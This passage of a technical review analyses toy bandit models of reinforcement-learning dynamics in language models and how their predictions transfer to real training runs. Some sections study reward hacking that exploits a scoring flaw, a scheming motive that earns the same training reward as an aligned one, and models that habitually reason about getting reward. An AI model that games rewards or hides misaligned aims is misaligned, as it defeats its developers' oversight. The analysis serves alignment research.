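But loss of variety doesn't fully explain the difference between −0.1 and 0. Suppose a prompt has two right answers, which the old policy gives 30% and 20% of the time, and all other answers are wrong. With an offset of −0.1, the right answers have weights of 0.33 and 0.22, and $W$ is only 0.1. If training on these samples continued until it settled, the second right answer would disappear at −0.1 too. The real runs took only 250 small steps between refreshes, probably far too few to settle. The old and new policies stay similar over so few steps, and the baseline then has little influence in the bandit. Shared parameters may therefore explain much of the difference. Repeating the offsets with fresh samples at every update would be a useful control, because the baseline should then make no difference on average.

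### Imitation and the KL penalty

Lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.1 to every answer's advantage, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) therefore describes the method as ordinary REINFORCE plus a term for imitating the older model. In a group of eight wrong answers, GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. With the lowered baseline, each gets +0.1, so the model repeats its mistakes slightly more often. Imitation can stabilise a network because it counteracts updates that lower the probability of answers, including right answers that become less likely when the model is trained against wrong ones.

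In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) proved that subtracting the average reward isn't enough to ensure that an update with old samples leaves the best policy unchanged. The update also needs either importance weights for whole answers or a KL penalty inside the reward.

The KL penalty works because it limits how far training lowers the probability of failed actions. In the three-action example, with a uniform reference policy and a penalty of strength 0.5, the best policy under the penalty has probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Subtracting $0.5\ln[\pi(a)/\pi_{\rm ref}(a)]$ from each reward gives 0.65 for all three actions, so every advantage is zero and learning stops, whichever policy produced the samples. If the worst action became rarer, its penalised reward would rise above the others and training would raise its probability again.

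Cao and colleagues also showed that, with the penalty in place, a slightly lower baseline makes the learner cautious about answers that the old data hardly cover. In their guarantee, the right offset shrinks as the number of prompts grows, whereas Arnal and colleagues suggest a fixed offset of about −0.1. Cao and colleagues' result is purely theoretical and assumes that nothing random enters the text from outside, so it does not cover models that use search engines.

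Results from language models don't yet show a clear advantage for the lower baseline over GRPO. Arnal and colleagues found that the lower baseline learned faster and reached higher accuracy in their tests with old samples, though they called for more testing. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares the two on seven mathematics benchmarks and reports an average of 48.4% for the lower baseline and 46.4% for GRPO. The lower baseline did better on four, including MATH-500 (79.2% against 70.2%), but worse on the three from the AMC and AIME competitions, such as AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5%).

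### The same weights in different software

Even fresh samples can come from a slightly different distribution than the current policy's. One program, built for speed, usually generates the answers, while another computes the updates. The two programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights.

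*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect. The researchers built VeXact, a program that generates answers with probabilities matching the training program's to the last bit. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with REINFORCE, using each batch for a single update, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a standard program for generating text. With vLLM, the training reward began to fall after step 280, dropping from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward and score kept rising, to 0.753 and 0.534.

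Both runs subtracted the average reward of the batch, which corresponds to an offset of zero. The bandit correctly predicts that this is safe with exactly fresh samples, but it does not explain the collapse under vLLM. If the sampling probabilities are slightly wrong, the bandit learns as if each action's reward, measured from the baseline, had been multiplied by a positive factor, so right answers would still become more likely relative to wrong ones.

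In a further test, which trained Qwen3-1.7B on simple arithmetic problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage during the first ten steps when vLLM generated the answers. None did when VeXact generated them. The researchers suggest that training exploits numerical quirks of its own software, so an apparent improvement may not carry over to the program that generates the answers. A bandit with one logit per action has only one set of probabilities to improve, so it leaves out this possible mismatch.

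It is still unclear whether this numerical error stays constant during training. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as roughly fixed, unlike the lag from old weights, which grows with each update. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes as the model trains, and that smaller updates can suppress it. If that is right, lowering the learning rate could help even when the software stays the same.

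### Corrections for single tokens

Most language-model software corrects old samples one token at a time, which leaves an error that the bandit can't represent because it treats an answer as one action. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a correction adjusts the probability of the next token but not that of the text before it. Suppose the old model began half its answers with a certain word and the current model begins 90% of its answers that way. Correcting the later tokens would still leave that opening in only half the training data.

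Failures that depend on the parts of an answer can also look different from the bandit's. In Deng and colleagues' search agents, about 60% of wrong attempts at step 140 began with a correct search that right attempts also made. Entropy in these agents rose sharply before the collapse, whereas in the runs with old samples, higher baselines made it fall faster. Entropy therefore gives some indication, before the reward drops, of which failure is under way.

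## Three actions: how the starting policy and early luck decide the outcome

A learner can often earn the same reward in different ways, such as by writing different programs that pass the same tests or by following different lines of reasoning to the same answer. In July 2026, Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, published a three-action bandit that shows how a learner comes to favour one well-rewarded action over another. In the simplest version, two actions earn the same top reward and the third earns less.

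### Why the likelier of two good actions pulls ahead

Under the softmax policy gradient, each logit moves by the action's probability times its advantage. Two actions with the same reward $r^*$ have the same advantage, so the gap between their logits, $D=y_1-y_2$, changes at the rate

$$\dot D=(\pi_1-\pi_2)(r^*-\bar r)$$

The third action always has some probability, so the average reward $\bar r$ stays below $r^*$ and the second factor is positive. The first factor has the same sign as $D$, because $\pi_1/\pi_2=e^D$. Whichever good action starts ahead therefore keeps gaining on the other. Barzdukas and colleagues published the first known proof, and the proof above is Geodesic's shorter version.

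Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether the weaker action eventually disappears, but it does. They showed that, for $v_a=e^{-y_a}$, the difference $v_2-v_1$ never changes and $v_3$ grows without limit. The updates also leave the sum of the logits unchanged, so the product $v_1v_2v_3$ is constant and $v_1v_2$ must shrink to zero. Since $v_1$ and $v_2$ stay a fixed distance apart, only the smaller one, $v_1$, can shrink to zero. The ratio $\pi_1/\pi_2=v_2/v_1$ therefore grows without limit.

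The same two constants give the whole path. Here is a learner that starts with 6% on one good action, 4% on the other and 90% on the bad one:

| Total probability of success | Likelier good action | Other good action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 6% | 4% | 1.5 |
| **50%** | 35% | 15% | 2.2 |
| **90%** | 73% | 17% | 4.4 |
| **99%** | 91% | 8% | 12 |

The weaker of the two good actions gains at first, because both take probability from the bad one. The stronger one then takes over slowly, because its reinforcement weakens as failures become rare. By contrast, a model rewarded for agreeing with itself keeps reinforcing its favourite answer. The ratio of the stronger action's probability to the weaker's eventually grows in proportion to the square root of time, so going from 12 to 120 takes about a hundred times as long as reaching 12 did.

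### Luck in the first few groups

If the two good actions start exactly equal, the equation keeps them equal. A real learner draws a small group of samples, so the first success breaks the tie. Geodesic simulated this with RLOO, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation and with one update per batch. If a group of eight samples contains one success, the successful action's logit rises by $\frac18\cdot\frac78=0.11$ times the learning rate, and the other good action's logit doesn't change. At a learning rate of 5, this makes the successful action 1.7 times as likely as the other good one.

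Geodesic's runs ended at very different policies despite identical starts. The spread was narrower with larger groups and smaller steps, because the updates then follow the average more closely. For a given amount of learning, the variance of $D$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the group size. If the two good actions start at 5% each, with a learning rate of 1 and groups of eight, one is typically about 3 times as likely as the other by the time the run succeeds 90% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and groups of 64, it is only about 1.15 times as likely. More than half of the variance arises while the success rate rises from 10% to 20%, because later updates amplify those early differences.

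Luck can matter in language models too. In Mao and colleagues' random-reward experiments, the version of the model that gained more on average also had more variable results. However, the luck there came from the rewards rather than from which of two good answers the model happened to sample.

### A reward hack that arrives late

Geodesic's next example has unequal rewards. A model can do a task faithfully, which works 80% of the time and so earns 0.8 on average, or exploit a flaw in the scoring, which always earns 1. Failure earns nothing. In the terms of the faulty-verifier model, the hack is a false positive. The learner moves to the hack if it and the faithful solution start equally likely, but moves to the faithful solution first if the hack starts out rare.

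That first destination isn't stable. Once the model is almost always faithful, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the hack still has an advantage of 0.2. The softmax gradient always ends at the highest reward if training continues for long enough. With the average equation and a start of 10% faithful and 1% hack, the path is:

| Time | Faithful | Hack | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10% | 1% | 0.09 |
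| **18** | 91% | 1.1% | 0.74 |
| **500** | 99.6% | 0.28% | 0.80 |
| **2,040** | 90% | 10% | 0.82 |
| **2,100** | 10% | 90% | 0.98 |

An inspection of this model at time 500 would show less hacking than at the start and a reward that had stopped rising. The switch to hacking comes much later and takes about 60 units of time. Lowering the hack's starting probability from 1% to 0.1% delays the switch more than a hundredfold, so with a favourable start, a real training run could easily end before the switch happens.

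Sampling makes the protection less reliable. In Geodesic's simulations with small groups and large steps, some starting policies that were safe under the average equation still led to the hack, because a few runs happened to sample it early.

### Two motives that earn the same reward

A model can also do the right thing for different reasons. Geodesic represents this by replacing the three actions with three motives. An ineffective motive usually fails, while an aligned motive usually succeeds, both in training and elsewhere. A misaligned motive does exactly as well as the aligned one in training but usually fails elsewhere. The policy is a mixture of the three, and training adjusts only their weights.

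Each motive then has an average training reward, and the equations are the same as for three actions. A model that starts 6% aligned and 4% misaligned is 91% aligned by the time it succeeds 99% of the time. Swapping the two starting shares makes it 91% misaligned instead, with exactly the same training reward curve. Geodesic ran training from three different starting splits, and the runs behaved indistinguishably during training. Only the run that started with more of the aligned motive did well outside training.

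The result depends on the motives earning exactly the same reward. Geodesic suggests that a scheming model might sometimes slip and act on its real aims during training. The scheming motive would then earn slightly less, and the honest motive could win from a much smaller starting share. The toy model also assumes that the motives are separate and that training never changes the behavior each one produces.

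Geodesic says in its post that its toy models "definitely aren't proof" of the same effects in language models, and describes them as aids to intuition. It lists other parameterisations, more actions and training on several tasks as open questions, and asks for experiments that would fit the equations to real data.

### Language models built as mixtures

As evidence, Geodesic cites Barzdukas and colleagues' Alice and Bob experiment, in which training a model on questions labelled A made it stop answering identical questions labelled B. Repeating the experiment on other models gave the same result. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained label and fell from 44% to zero on the other label.

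The effect also occurs without names or labels. In one version, the model answered A questions and refused B questions when it reasoned in English, and did the reverse when it reasoned in Chinese. The reward depended only on the final answers to B questions. After training, the share of A questions on which the model reasoned in Chinese rose from 40% to 95%, and its accuracy on A questions fell from 55% to 11%. In another version, the two kinds of question were unlabeled and came from different reading and science tests, and accuracy on the untrained kind fell to zero.

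In these experiments, training selects one component of a mixture, but they don't test the claim about ties, because Alice earns reward on A questions and Bob earns none. Barzdukas and colleagues came closer to testing it. They fine-tuned a model on examples from three policies, each of which answered questions dated up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. The policy with a 2024 cutoff supplied 80% of the examples, the one with a 2025 cutoff 15%, and the one with a 2026 cutoff 5%. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to 2025 questions, on which the 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward.

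The 2025 policy ended with 81%, which doesn't settle whether the 2025 and 2026 policies kept their ratio of three to one or followed the softmax equation. If they had kept that ratio and the 2024 policy had vanished, the 2025 policy would have 75%. Under the softmax equation, it would have about 83% when the 2024 policy had fallen to 10%. A second round of training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 policy to 96%, so it hadn't died out. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

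Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is small and artificial. They replaced the labels, names and simple questions one at a time, but found it hard to replace them all at once. So the experiments show only that this kind of failure is possible in a language model.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *G2RPO*, tested ties in models not built as mixtures. They proved that GRPO's average motion concentrates probability on one correct approach to a problem, then trained two models on mathematics with groups of 16 answers and no KL penalty. To count approaches, they used a separate model to convert each answer to a vector and grouped similar vectors. The average number of distinct correct groups per problem fell from 2.35 to 1.97 in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 3.36 to 1.45 in a 14-billion-parameter one. The fall is more convincing because accuracy rose in both models,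 which left more correct answers to group. The measurements don't show whether the approach that was most likely at the start became the dominant one.

Rad and colleagues then gave extra credit to correct answers from rarer groups. The counts rose to 6.40 and 10.25, and accuracy on two AIME competitions was 1.4 to 7.9 points higher than with plain GRPO. Some of the new groups may differ only in wording, since the bonus rewards any difference that puts answers in separate groups.

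The starting policy can also matter because it produces no good actions to reinforce. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write formal descriptions of business processes. When the model had not first been fine-tuned on the task, its sampled answers were uniformly poor, so comparing them taught it little, and it converged to low-quality output.

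### Reward-seeking and the variety of tasks

*Physics of RL*, a blog post from March 2026, adds many tasks and asks when training would produce a model that habitually reasons about how to get reward. It splits a model's attempts at a task into those that involve such reasoning, with probability $p$, and those that don't. If the two kinds succeed at rates $x$ and $y$, the expected reward is

$$px+(1-p)y$$

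Reward-seeking becomes more common when its success rate, $x$, exceeds the success rate of ordinary attempts, $y$. Each rate improves in proportion to how often the model makes that kind of attempt. When reward-seeking starts out rare, nearly all attempts are ordinary, so $y$ may catch up with $x$ before the probability of reward-seeking, $p$, has grown much.

More varied training can change the outcome if reward-seeking carries over between tasks better than ordinary skills do. Suppose a tenth of each task's push towards reward-seeking carries over to every other task. With 100 tasks, the push on each is 10.9 times as strong as it would be with one task, while a skill that doesn't carry over improves no faster than before. The post calls the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking wins the critical diversity. In its simulations, this number plotted against the starting probability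 of reward-seeking was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplied the required number of tasks by about the same factor.

A simplified version shows where such a line can come from. Suppose reward-seeking has an edge $g$ on each of $N$ tasks, the edge lasts for a time $T$, and every push carries over fully. While $p$ is small, gradient ascent on one logit gives $\dot p\approx Ngp^2$. Starting from $p_0$, reward-seeking takes off in time only if

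$$N>\frac{1}{gTp_0}$$

The post lists several unrealistic assumptions: that getting better at one kind of attempt doesn't help with the other, that effects from different tasks simply add up, and that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not. One reader objected that the model doesn't penalize reward-seeking for the extra reasoning about the grader, which might not be worthwhile in a task that is easy to learn directly.

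The post doesn't test this prediction on language models, and says that elaborating the toy model further probably isn't worthwhile until experiments confirm some of its features. It proposes fine-tuning language models to have a known starting rate of reward-seeking, then training them on different numbers of tasks. Suitable methods and models already exist. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses fine-tuning to raise or lower the probability of a target behaviour before reinforcement learning, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned to follow the preferences of different authorities. Measuring how well each kind of skill carries over would be harder.

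### The policy cliff

Answers rarely earn exactly the same reward, but they often earn nearly the same. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that a small change in reward can then change the best policy abruptly, even though the best achievable total reward changes little. If no single reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, that total changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount. For example, if two answers earn 1 and 1.001, the best policy always gives the second. If the second answer's reward drops by 0.002, the best policy always gives the first.

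Xu uses this to explain several failures of language models. For example, if reward depends only on the final answer, sound reasoning and a shortcut with an invented justification score equally, and a tiny error in the reward can favour either. This sensitivity can also be useful, because a small bonus for the preferred behaviour is enough to break the tie.

The cliff concerns the best policy, however, and a learner may take a very long time to reach it. With rewards of 1 and 1.001, a softmax learner that starts with 1% probability on the better answer needs about 54,000 units of time to reach 50%, a thousand times as long as with a reward difference of 1. In a run of realistic length, such a small difference would hardly matter, and the starting policy would decide the outcome. A tie-breaking bonus therefore has to be large enough to change the policy before training ends.

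### Natural gradients and an entropy bonus

Much of this depends on the learning rule. The natural policy gradient follows the replicator equation, in which each logit moves by its action's advantage alone. The logit gap between two equally rewarded actions therefore stays constant ($\dot D=0$), and actions that start at 6% and 4% keep their ratio of 1.5 however long training lasts. Sampling can still shift the ratio by chance, but the average update no longer amplifies the shift.

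The late reward hack changes even more under the natural gradient. From the same start of 10% faithful and 1% hack, the faithful solution peaks at about 71%, and the hack overtakes it after 11.5 units of time, compared with about 2,070 for the softmax learner. Starting the hack at 0.1% instead of 1% only doubles the delay. A favourable start therefore protects a softmax learner far better than a natural-gradient one.

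The straight-line boundary for reward-seeking also disappears under the replicator equation. In the simplified version, $\dot p=Ngp$, so the required number of tasks grows only with $\ln(1/p_0)$. If the starting probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the softmax rule needs a thousand times as many tasks and the replicator rule needs twice as many. Language model training follows neither rule exactly. The logits depend on shared parameters, and optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps, so it isn't clear which prediction is closer.

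An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying spread out, removes the influence of the starting policy in the long run. With a bonus of strength $\tau$, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, so equally rewarded actions end up equally likely. Xu proved that the bonus also makes the best policy change gradually with the rewards instead of jumping. At $\tau=0.1$, changing the difference between two rewards from zero to 0.01 moves the best policy only from 50% to 52.5%. An early lead can still grow, though. With two good actions and a bad one worth 0, a small lead of one good action over the other grows until the learner succeeds about 88% of the time. The bonus begins to shrink the lead only after that, so a run that stops early would keep it.

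With the bonus, a good starting policy also no longer protects the learner. At $\tau=0.1$, the learner in the hacking example ends at 88% hack and 12% faithful, wherever it starts. A KL penalty of the same strength towards the starting policy gives 42% hack and 57% faithful, because it multiplies each action's final weight by its starting probability. The penalty also preserves the starting ratio of two equally rewarded actions, even when that ratio is bad.

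## What the nine cases share, and how to carry a finding upward

Larger systems have matched the nine small models to very different degrees. The weakest match is a resemblance, where the larger system behaves similarly. A match in direction means changing a setting moved the outcome the way predicted from the small model, and a match in ratio means it did so by about the predicted factor. The strictest test is a numerical threshold, the value of the setting at which the outcome should change.

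| Small model | Variable tracked | Setting that controls stability | Prediction | Largest system tested | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching pennies** | distance from equilibrium | type of step; damping | simultaneous steps spiral outwards unless a penalty damps them | image generators | direction |
| **Rock-paper-scissors; two roads** | policies; share of drivers | tie payoffs; step size times traffic | chaos | one-block transformer, supervised | resemblance |
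| **Random games** | action probabilities | memory loss divided by intensity of choice | learning settles above a threshold | simulated games | untested in language models |
| **Two states, one weight** | the weight | amount of bootstrapping; source of the data | value estimates explode | 57 Atari games | direction, for two ingredients of three |
| **Cyclic preferences** | distance from equilibrium | strength of the penalty | a penalty stops the cycling | Stratego; language models up to 8 billion parameters | resemblance |
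| **Faulty verifier** | share of wrong answers | $J$ | accuracy rises above $J=0$ and falls below it | Qwen2.5-3B | threshold |
| **Self-agreement** | share of the leading answer | strength of a bonus for rare answers | collapse below 0.514 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | threshold and ratio |
| **Old samples** | action probabilities | baseline minus average reward | collapse at zero and above | Llama-3.1-8B | threshold |
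| **Three actions** | gap between two logits | starting policy | the best-rewarded action wins; in a tie, the likelier one does | Gemma 3 27B, trained as a mixture | direction; ties untested |

The three toy models whose thresholds matched those of the larger models are all bandits that treat a whole answer as one action. Their settings also mean the same thing in both systems, so a verifier's error rates, a bonus in the reward and an offset on the baseline need no conversion. A step size in matching pennies, by contrast, has no exact counterpart in an image generator with a different optimiser.

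Two of the three predicted thresholds are zero, which makes them easier to predict correctly. Almost any model of learning from rewards implies that a verifier stops helping once it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so a threshold at $J=0$ does little to distinguish the bandit from other models. The self-agreement model's prediction of 0.514 is much more specific.

### Why thresholds carry over better than speeds

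The same bandits predicted other quantities poorly. The faulty-verifier equation predicted a collapse about 2,000 times slower than the one observed, and the bandit for old samples implied that training accuracy would rise in runs where it fell.

A threshold marks the point where two pushes balance, and anything that multiplies both pushes equally leaves that point where it was. Hwang and Hwang proved a version of this for neural networks. Let $V$ be the velocity that the small model gives the logits, $B$ the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$, and $A$ the optimiser's rescaling of the gradient. The parameters then move as

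$$\dot\theta=A\,B^{\top}V$$

Suppose the network could change any logit for any prompt without changing the others, so that the rows of $B$ are independent. If $A$ is positive definite, as it is for common optimisers, the right-hand side is zero only when $V$ is zero. The network therefore stops at the same policies as the small model, although $A$ and $B$ can change its training speed by orders of magnitude.

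The result assumes exact gradients and no momentum, and Hwang and Hwang did not check the independence condition in their language models. The result also doesn't guarantee that learning stays at those policies. In their model with ordered actions, the optimiser's rescaling can destabilise a policy that is stable under plain gradient descent.

A feature that multiplies only one of the pushes does move the threshold. If GRPO divides the reward's push by a standard deviation $\sigma$ but does not divide an exploration term of strength $c$, the pushes balance at the same point as they would with no division and an exploration strength of $c\sigma$. Using a predicted threshold therefore requires checking which steps in the training code skip each term.

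### From a small model to a language model in five steps

The more successful cases suggest a procedure:

1. Choose a variable that you can measure in both systems, such as the share of samples that give the same final answer.
2. Derive a threshold or a ratio from the small model. A ratio is often safer, because unknown conversion factors cancel.
3. Write down the prediction before the run, with the results that would refute it and what the most likely rival explanation predicts.
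4. Test the prediction at intermediate scales before trying the full task.
5. Restore the features that the small model omits, one at a time: sampling noise, clipping, the optimiser, shared parameters, and data that change during training.

The self-agreement study comes closest to this. Its variable, the leading answer's share, is known exactly in the bandit and in the test with one-letter answers. For full solutions, Hwang and Hwang had to estimate it from 32 samples per problem. A problem whose leading answer had a true probability of 90% would meet their 95% threshold for collapse about 16% of the time by chance, so the measured share of collapsed problems is slightly imprecise.

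If GRPO's division applies to the reward but not to the smoothing, the smoothing needed to undo a collapse should rise by a factor of 2.07 under a majority vote and 6.55 under the agreement reward. With one-letter answers and a majority vote, the measured factor was between 1.89 and 2.13. This is a stricter test than predicting only that the division raises the threshold, since either factor would have satisfied that prediction. For full solutions, moving the bonus from before the division to after it should raise its threshold by a factor of 2.7, and the measured factor was between 2.0 and 4.0.

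With the small network, they could restore some features separately, such as the optimiser. They could also account for the effect of sampling in advance, because sampling in groups of $G$ should multiply the thresholds for the agreement reward by $(G-2)/G$, which is 0.875 for groups of 16.

The last stage moved from letters to full solutions, which introduced an unlimited set of answers, many tokens per answer and samples with no answer, all at the same time. When the leading answer then settled at a smaller share than predicted, the experiment couldn't show which of these changes was responsible. A useful intermediate test would have the model write a full solution but choose its final answer from ten options.

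### When an equation can replace random updates

A few variables are enough only if their current values determine how they will change. The bandit models meet this condition by simplifying: they replace random updates with an equation and all possible answers with a few actions.

One update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the policy by $\eta$ times the average motion, plus an error of order $\eta^2$. A fixed stretch of learning takes a number of updates proportional to $1/\eta$, so these errors add up to order $\eta$ and disappear as $\eta$ shrinks. Sampling noise, which Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift in a small population, disappears more slowly. Over the same stretch, it adds up to about $\sqrt{\eta/G}$ for groups of $G$ answers.

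This argument covers only a fixed stretch of learning, because given enough time, noise can push a policy past a tipping point that it would never cross under the average equation. Rad and colleagues' equation also requires fresh samples and steps too small for clipping to matter.

An equation for one prompt assumes many small updates on that prompt, but real training may provide very few. Rad and colleagues trained for two passes through the data, so each training problem got two groups of eight answers and the validation problems got none. Nearly all of the change in accuracy on any problem must therefore have come from training on other problems. The bandit can still describe this if the problems push the shared parameters in similar directions, so that the whole set behaves like one large bandit. Hwang and Hwang's tests came closer to meeting the assumption, because each mathematics problem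 came up about 25 times in 200 steps and each one-letter question about 450 times in 900 steps.

### When many answers can count as one

Rad and colleagues assign every possible text to a mode and add up the probabilities within each mode. This grouping is exact under the replicator equation if all texts in a mode earn the same average reward, because their probabilities then grow at the same relative rate, and so does their sum.

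Under the softmax policy gradient it isn't exact. If every text had its own logit, the probability $P_h$ of a mode with advantage $A_h$ would follow

$$\dot P_h=P_h\,(s_hP_hA_h-C),\qquad s_h=\sum_{y\in h}\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{P_h}\Big)^2$$

where $C$ is the same for every mode. The factor $s_h$ is the chance that two answers from the mode match word for word. For long solutions it is almost zero, so a model with a separate logit for every text would hardly learn at all.

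Treating the mode as one action sets $s_h$ to 1. This assumes that rewarding one answer raises the probability of all its paraphrases, which shared parameters make plausible but don't guarantee. The predicted speed then also depends on how finely the answers are sorted into modes. With one right mode and one wrong one, splitting the right mode into two equally likely modes slows predicted learning by a quarter, although the texts are the same. The split doesn't change whether accuracy rises or falls, which is another reason thresholds carry over better than speeds.

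Answers in the same mode must also have the same chance of a verifier error. To use $J$, Gupta and Joshi require that this chance depend only on whether the answer is right. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* gives reason to doubt that real software tests meet this condition. Models from three unrelated families produced the same characteristic wrong programs before any training, and the programming tasks where tests missed the most errors for one family tended to be the same for the others (correlations of 0.69 to 0.75). An average $J$ across tasks can therefore hide tasks where the models' most common mistake passes every test.

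### Different causes, one curve

Even a good match can be accidental, because many mechanisms make reward rise and then fall. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (July 2026), agents that received an extra reward for prediction ended with no successes, and the paper traces this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. But an eight-billion-parameter model also fell to zero success when the prediction task was a separate term in the loss, which the division does not affect. In one such run, the model's responses shrank from 179 tokens per step to 36, and every attempt in every group failed. The success curve alone would not have shown which cause was responsible.

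Researchers have proposed at least three reasons why training on old samples can fail. Arnal and colleagues point to the baseline, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points to the lack of a limit on how far training lowers the probability of old failures. *ASymPO* (2026) describes an imbalance between right and wrong answers. An answer's contribution to the loss is its advantage times the average negative log-probability of its tokens. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so the contributions of right and wrong answers cancel only if that average is the same for both. If it is 0.2 for the right answers and 0.6 for the wrong ones, the wrong answers contribute three times as much.

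Sometimes one intervention fits two explanations. Lowering the baseline keeps the bandit below its threshold, but Cao and colleagues and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* interpret the same change as imitation of the older policy. The update is identical under both interpretations, so measuring the bandit's threshold more precisely can't distinguish them. An experiment could instead keep the baseline at the average and add imitation of old answers to unrelated prompts. If that also prevented the collapse, the bandit explanation would look incomplete, because its threshold concerns answers to the same prompt.

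Removing suspected causes one by one is more informative than comparing curves. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* did this with a four-billion-parameter agent. Average success over the last six training checks was 1.0% with the prediction reward and 49.5% without it. Keeping the reward but removing the division gave 51.6%, and keeping both but discarding groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%. The collapse therefore required the reward, the division and the all-failure groups together.

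### A record of predictions that failed

Before each run finished, the same study's author, Yu Wang, posted a digest of the prediction for that run in a public file. A digest is a short code computed from a text, and it lets anyone check later that the text hasn't changed.

The predictions start from one line of algebra. If every attempt in a group fails, the rewards differ only through the prediction score $s_i$, which enters with weight $\lambda$. Ignoring a small penalty for invalid actions, GRPO's advantage is

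$$\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

The weight cancels, so making the extra reward smaller shouldn't make it safer. Here are seven of the predictions:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 have the same effect | right: advantages reached 7.2 to 9.1 in size, and all three runs collapsed |
| Without the division, there is no collapse | right |
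| Groups of 8 delay the collapse but don't prevent it | right: step 135, compared with 85 for groups of 4 |
| Groups of 16 delay it further | half right: the run collapsed, but at step 80 |
| Weaker models collapse earlier, and the largest last | wrong: step 30 for 1.7 billion parameters, 85 for 4 billion, 65 for 8 billion |
| A reward for improvement in prediction is safe | wrong: success ended at 28.1% |
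| Random rewards with the same variance cause collapse | half right: success fell to 23.4% but did not stay at zero |

The group-size trend rested on two points. Doubling the group from four to eight delayed the collapse by 50 steps, from step 85 to step 135. A similar delay for groups of sixteen would have put the collapse at step 185, after the end of the 150-step runs, but the run with groups of sixteen reversed the trend. Luck may explain the whole pattern, since each group size had only one main run. A second run with groups of four collapsed around step 55 instead of 85, since by step 125 it had been at zero for 70 steps.

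Of the 21 predictions that the paper lists with outcomes, 13 came true without qualification. That count is a little generous because one entry gave an interpretation for either of two results, so it could hardly fail, although committing to both in advance did stop the author from choosing an interpretation afterwards. The successful predictions were mostly about which ingredients matter and which interventions work, but one correctly put the smallest model's collapse at around step 30. The prediction about model size failed. The explanation that replaced it, a race between learning to predict and learning the task, was proposed after the results and needs a new test.

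All these runs used Qwen3 models, and many settings were run only once. Some conclusions changed on re-evaluation. For example, a reward for the agent's stated confidence had seemed harmless when the agent scored 49.5%, but the final agent scored 38.6% on 140 games.

### Small real models

Researchers can also study the failures of large models with less compute by training a small model of the same kind. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this for ordinary language-model pretraining, without reinforcement learning, in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*. Teams had reported instabilities in large transformers that did not appear in smaller ones with the same settings. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two of them in small models by raising the learning rate, and found that the remedies used in large runs worked there too. They also predicted some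 instabilities from how internal signals grew with model size.

Khatri and colleagues applied a related idea to reinforcement learning. They fitted S-shaped curves to performance against compute and used shorter runs to forecast the performance of longer ones, including their largest run.

Small real models include tokens, shared parameters and a real optimiser, so they can reveal failures that nobody would think to put in a bandit, and they can rank practical remedies. But a trial that finds a threshold at some learning rate doesn't explain why the threshold is there or predict whether it will move when the group size changes. A formula such as $1/\ln(G-1)$ gives the threshold for untested group sizes.

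A smooth curve fitted to the healthy part of a run also can't forecast a sudden failure later on, because it has no term for one. Some of the designs that Khatri and colleagues tried failed only late in training. Experiments on a bandit could at least help researchers decide what to monitor until then.

### Looking for a few variables inside a large run

Researchers can also start from a large run and check whether its weights change in a simple way. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared each weight matrix before and after reinforcement learning. They split the change into components of decreasing size, kept only the largest and scaled it up to the size of the full change. Models rebuilt this way kept an average of 99.17% of the trained models' reasoning performance. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation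 did not show this pattern.

The abstract describes this as recovering over 99% of the gains, but the figure is the rebuilt model's accuracy divided by the trained model's, so it includes accuracy the model had before training. If training raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, a rebuilt model that scores 79.2% has 99% of the trained model's accuracy but only 92% of the gain.

Cai and colleagues also found that the main component changed almost linearly during training. They used this trend to predict later weights from early ones with an average error below 5%, and report that extrapolation can make training up to 2.5 times as fast. The forecasts are better evidence than the linear fits between weights and accuracy, because a fit with thousands of inputs and only a few saved versions of a model can look good by chance.

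The straight path doesn't conflict with the very different cycles and sudden transitions of the small models, because the experiments concern training that improved the language models. A straight-line forecast made before a collapse would miss it. The low dimension is also relative, since a language model has hundreds of weight matrices, each with its own main component.

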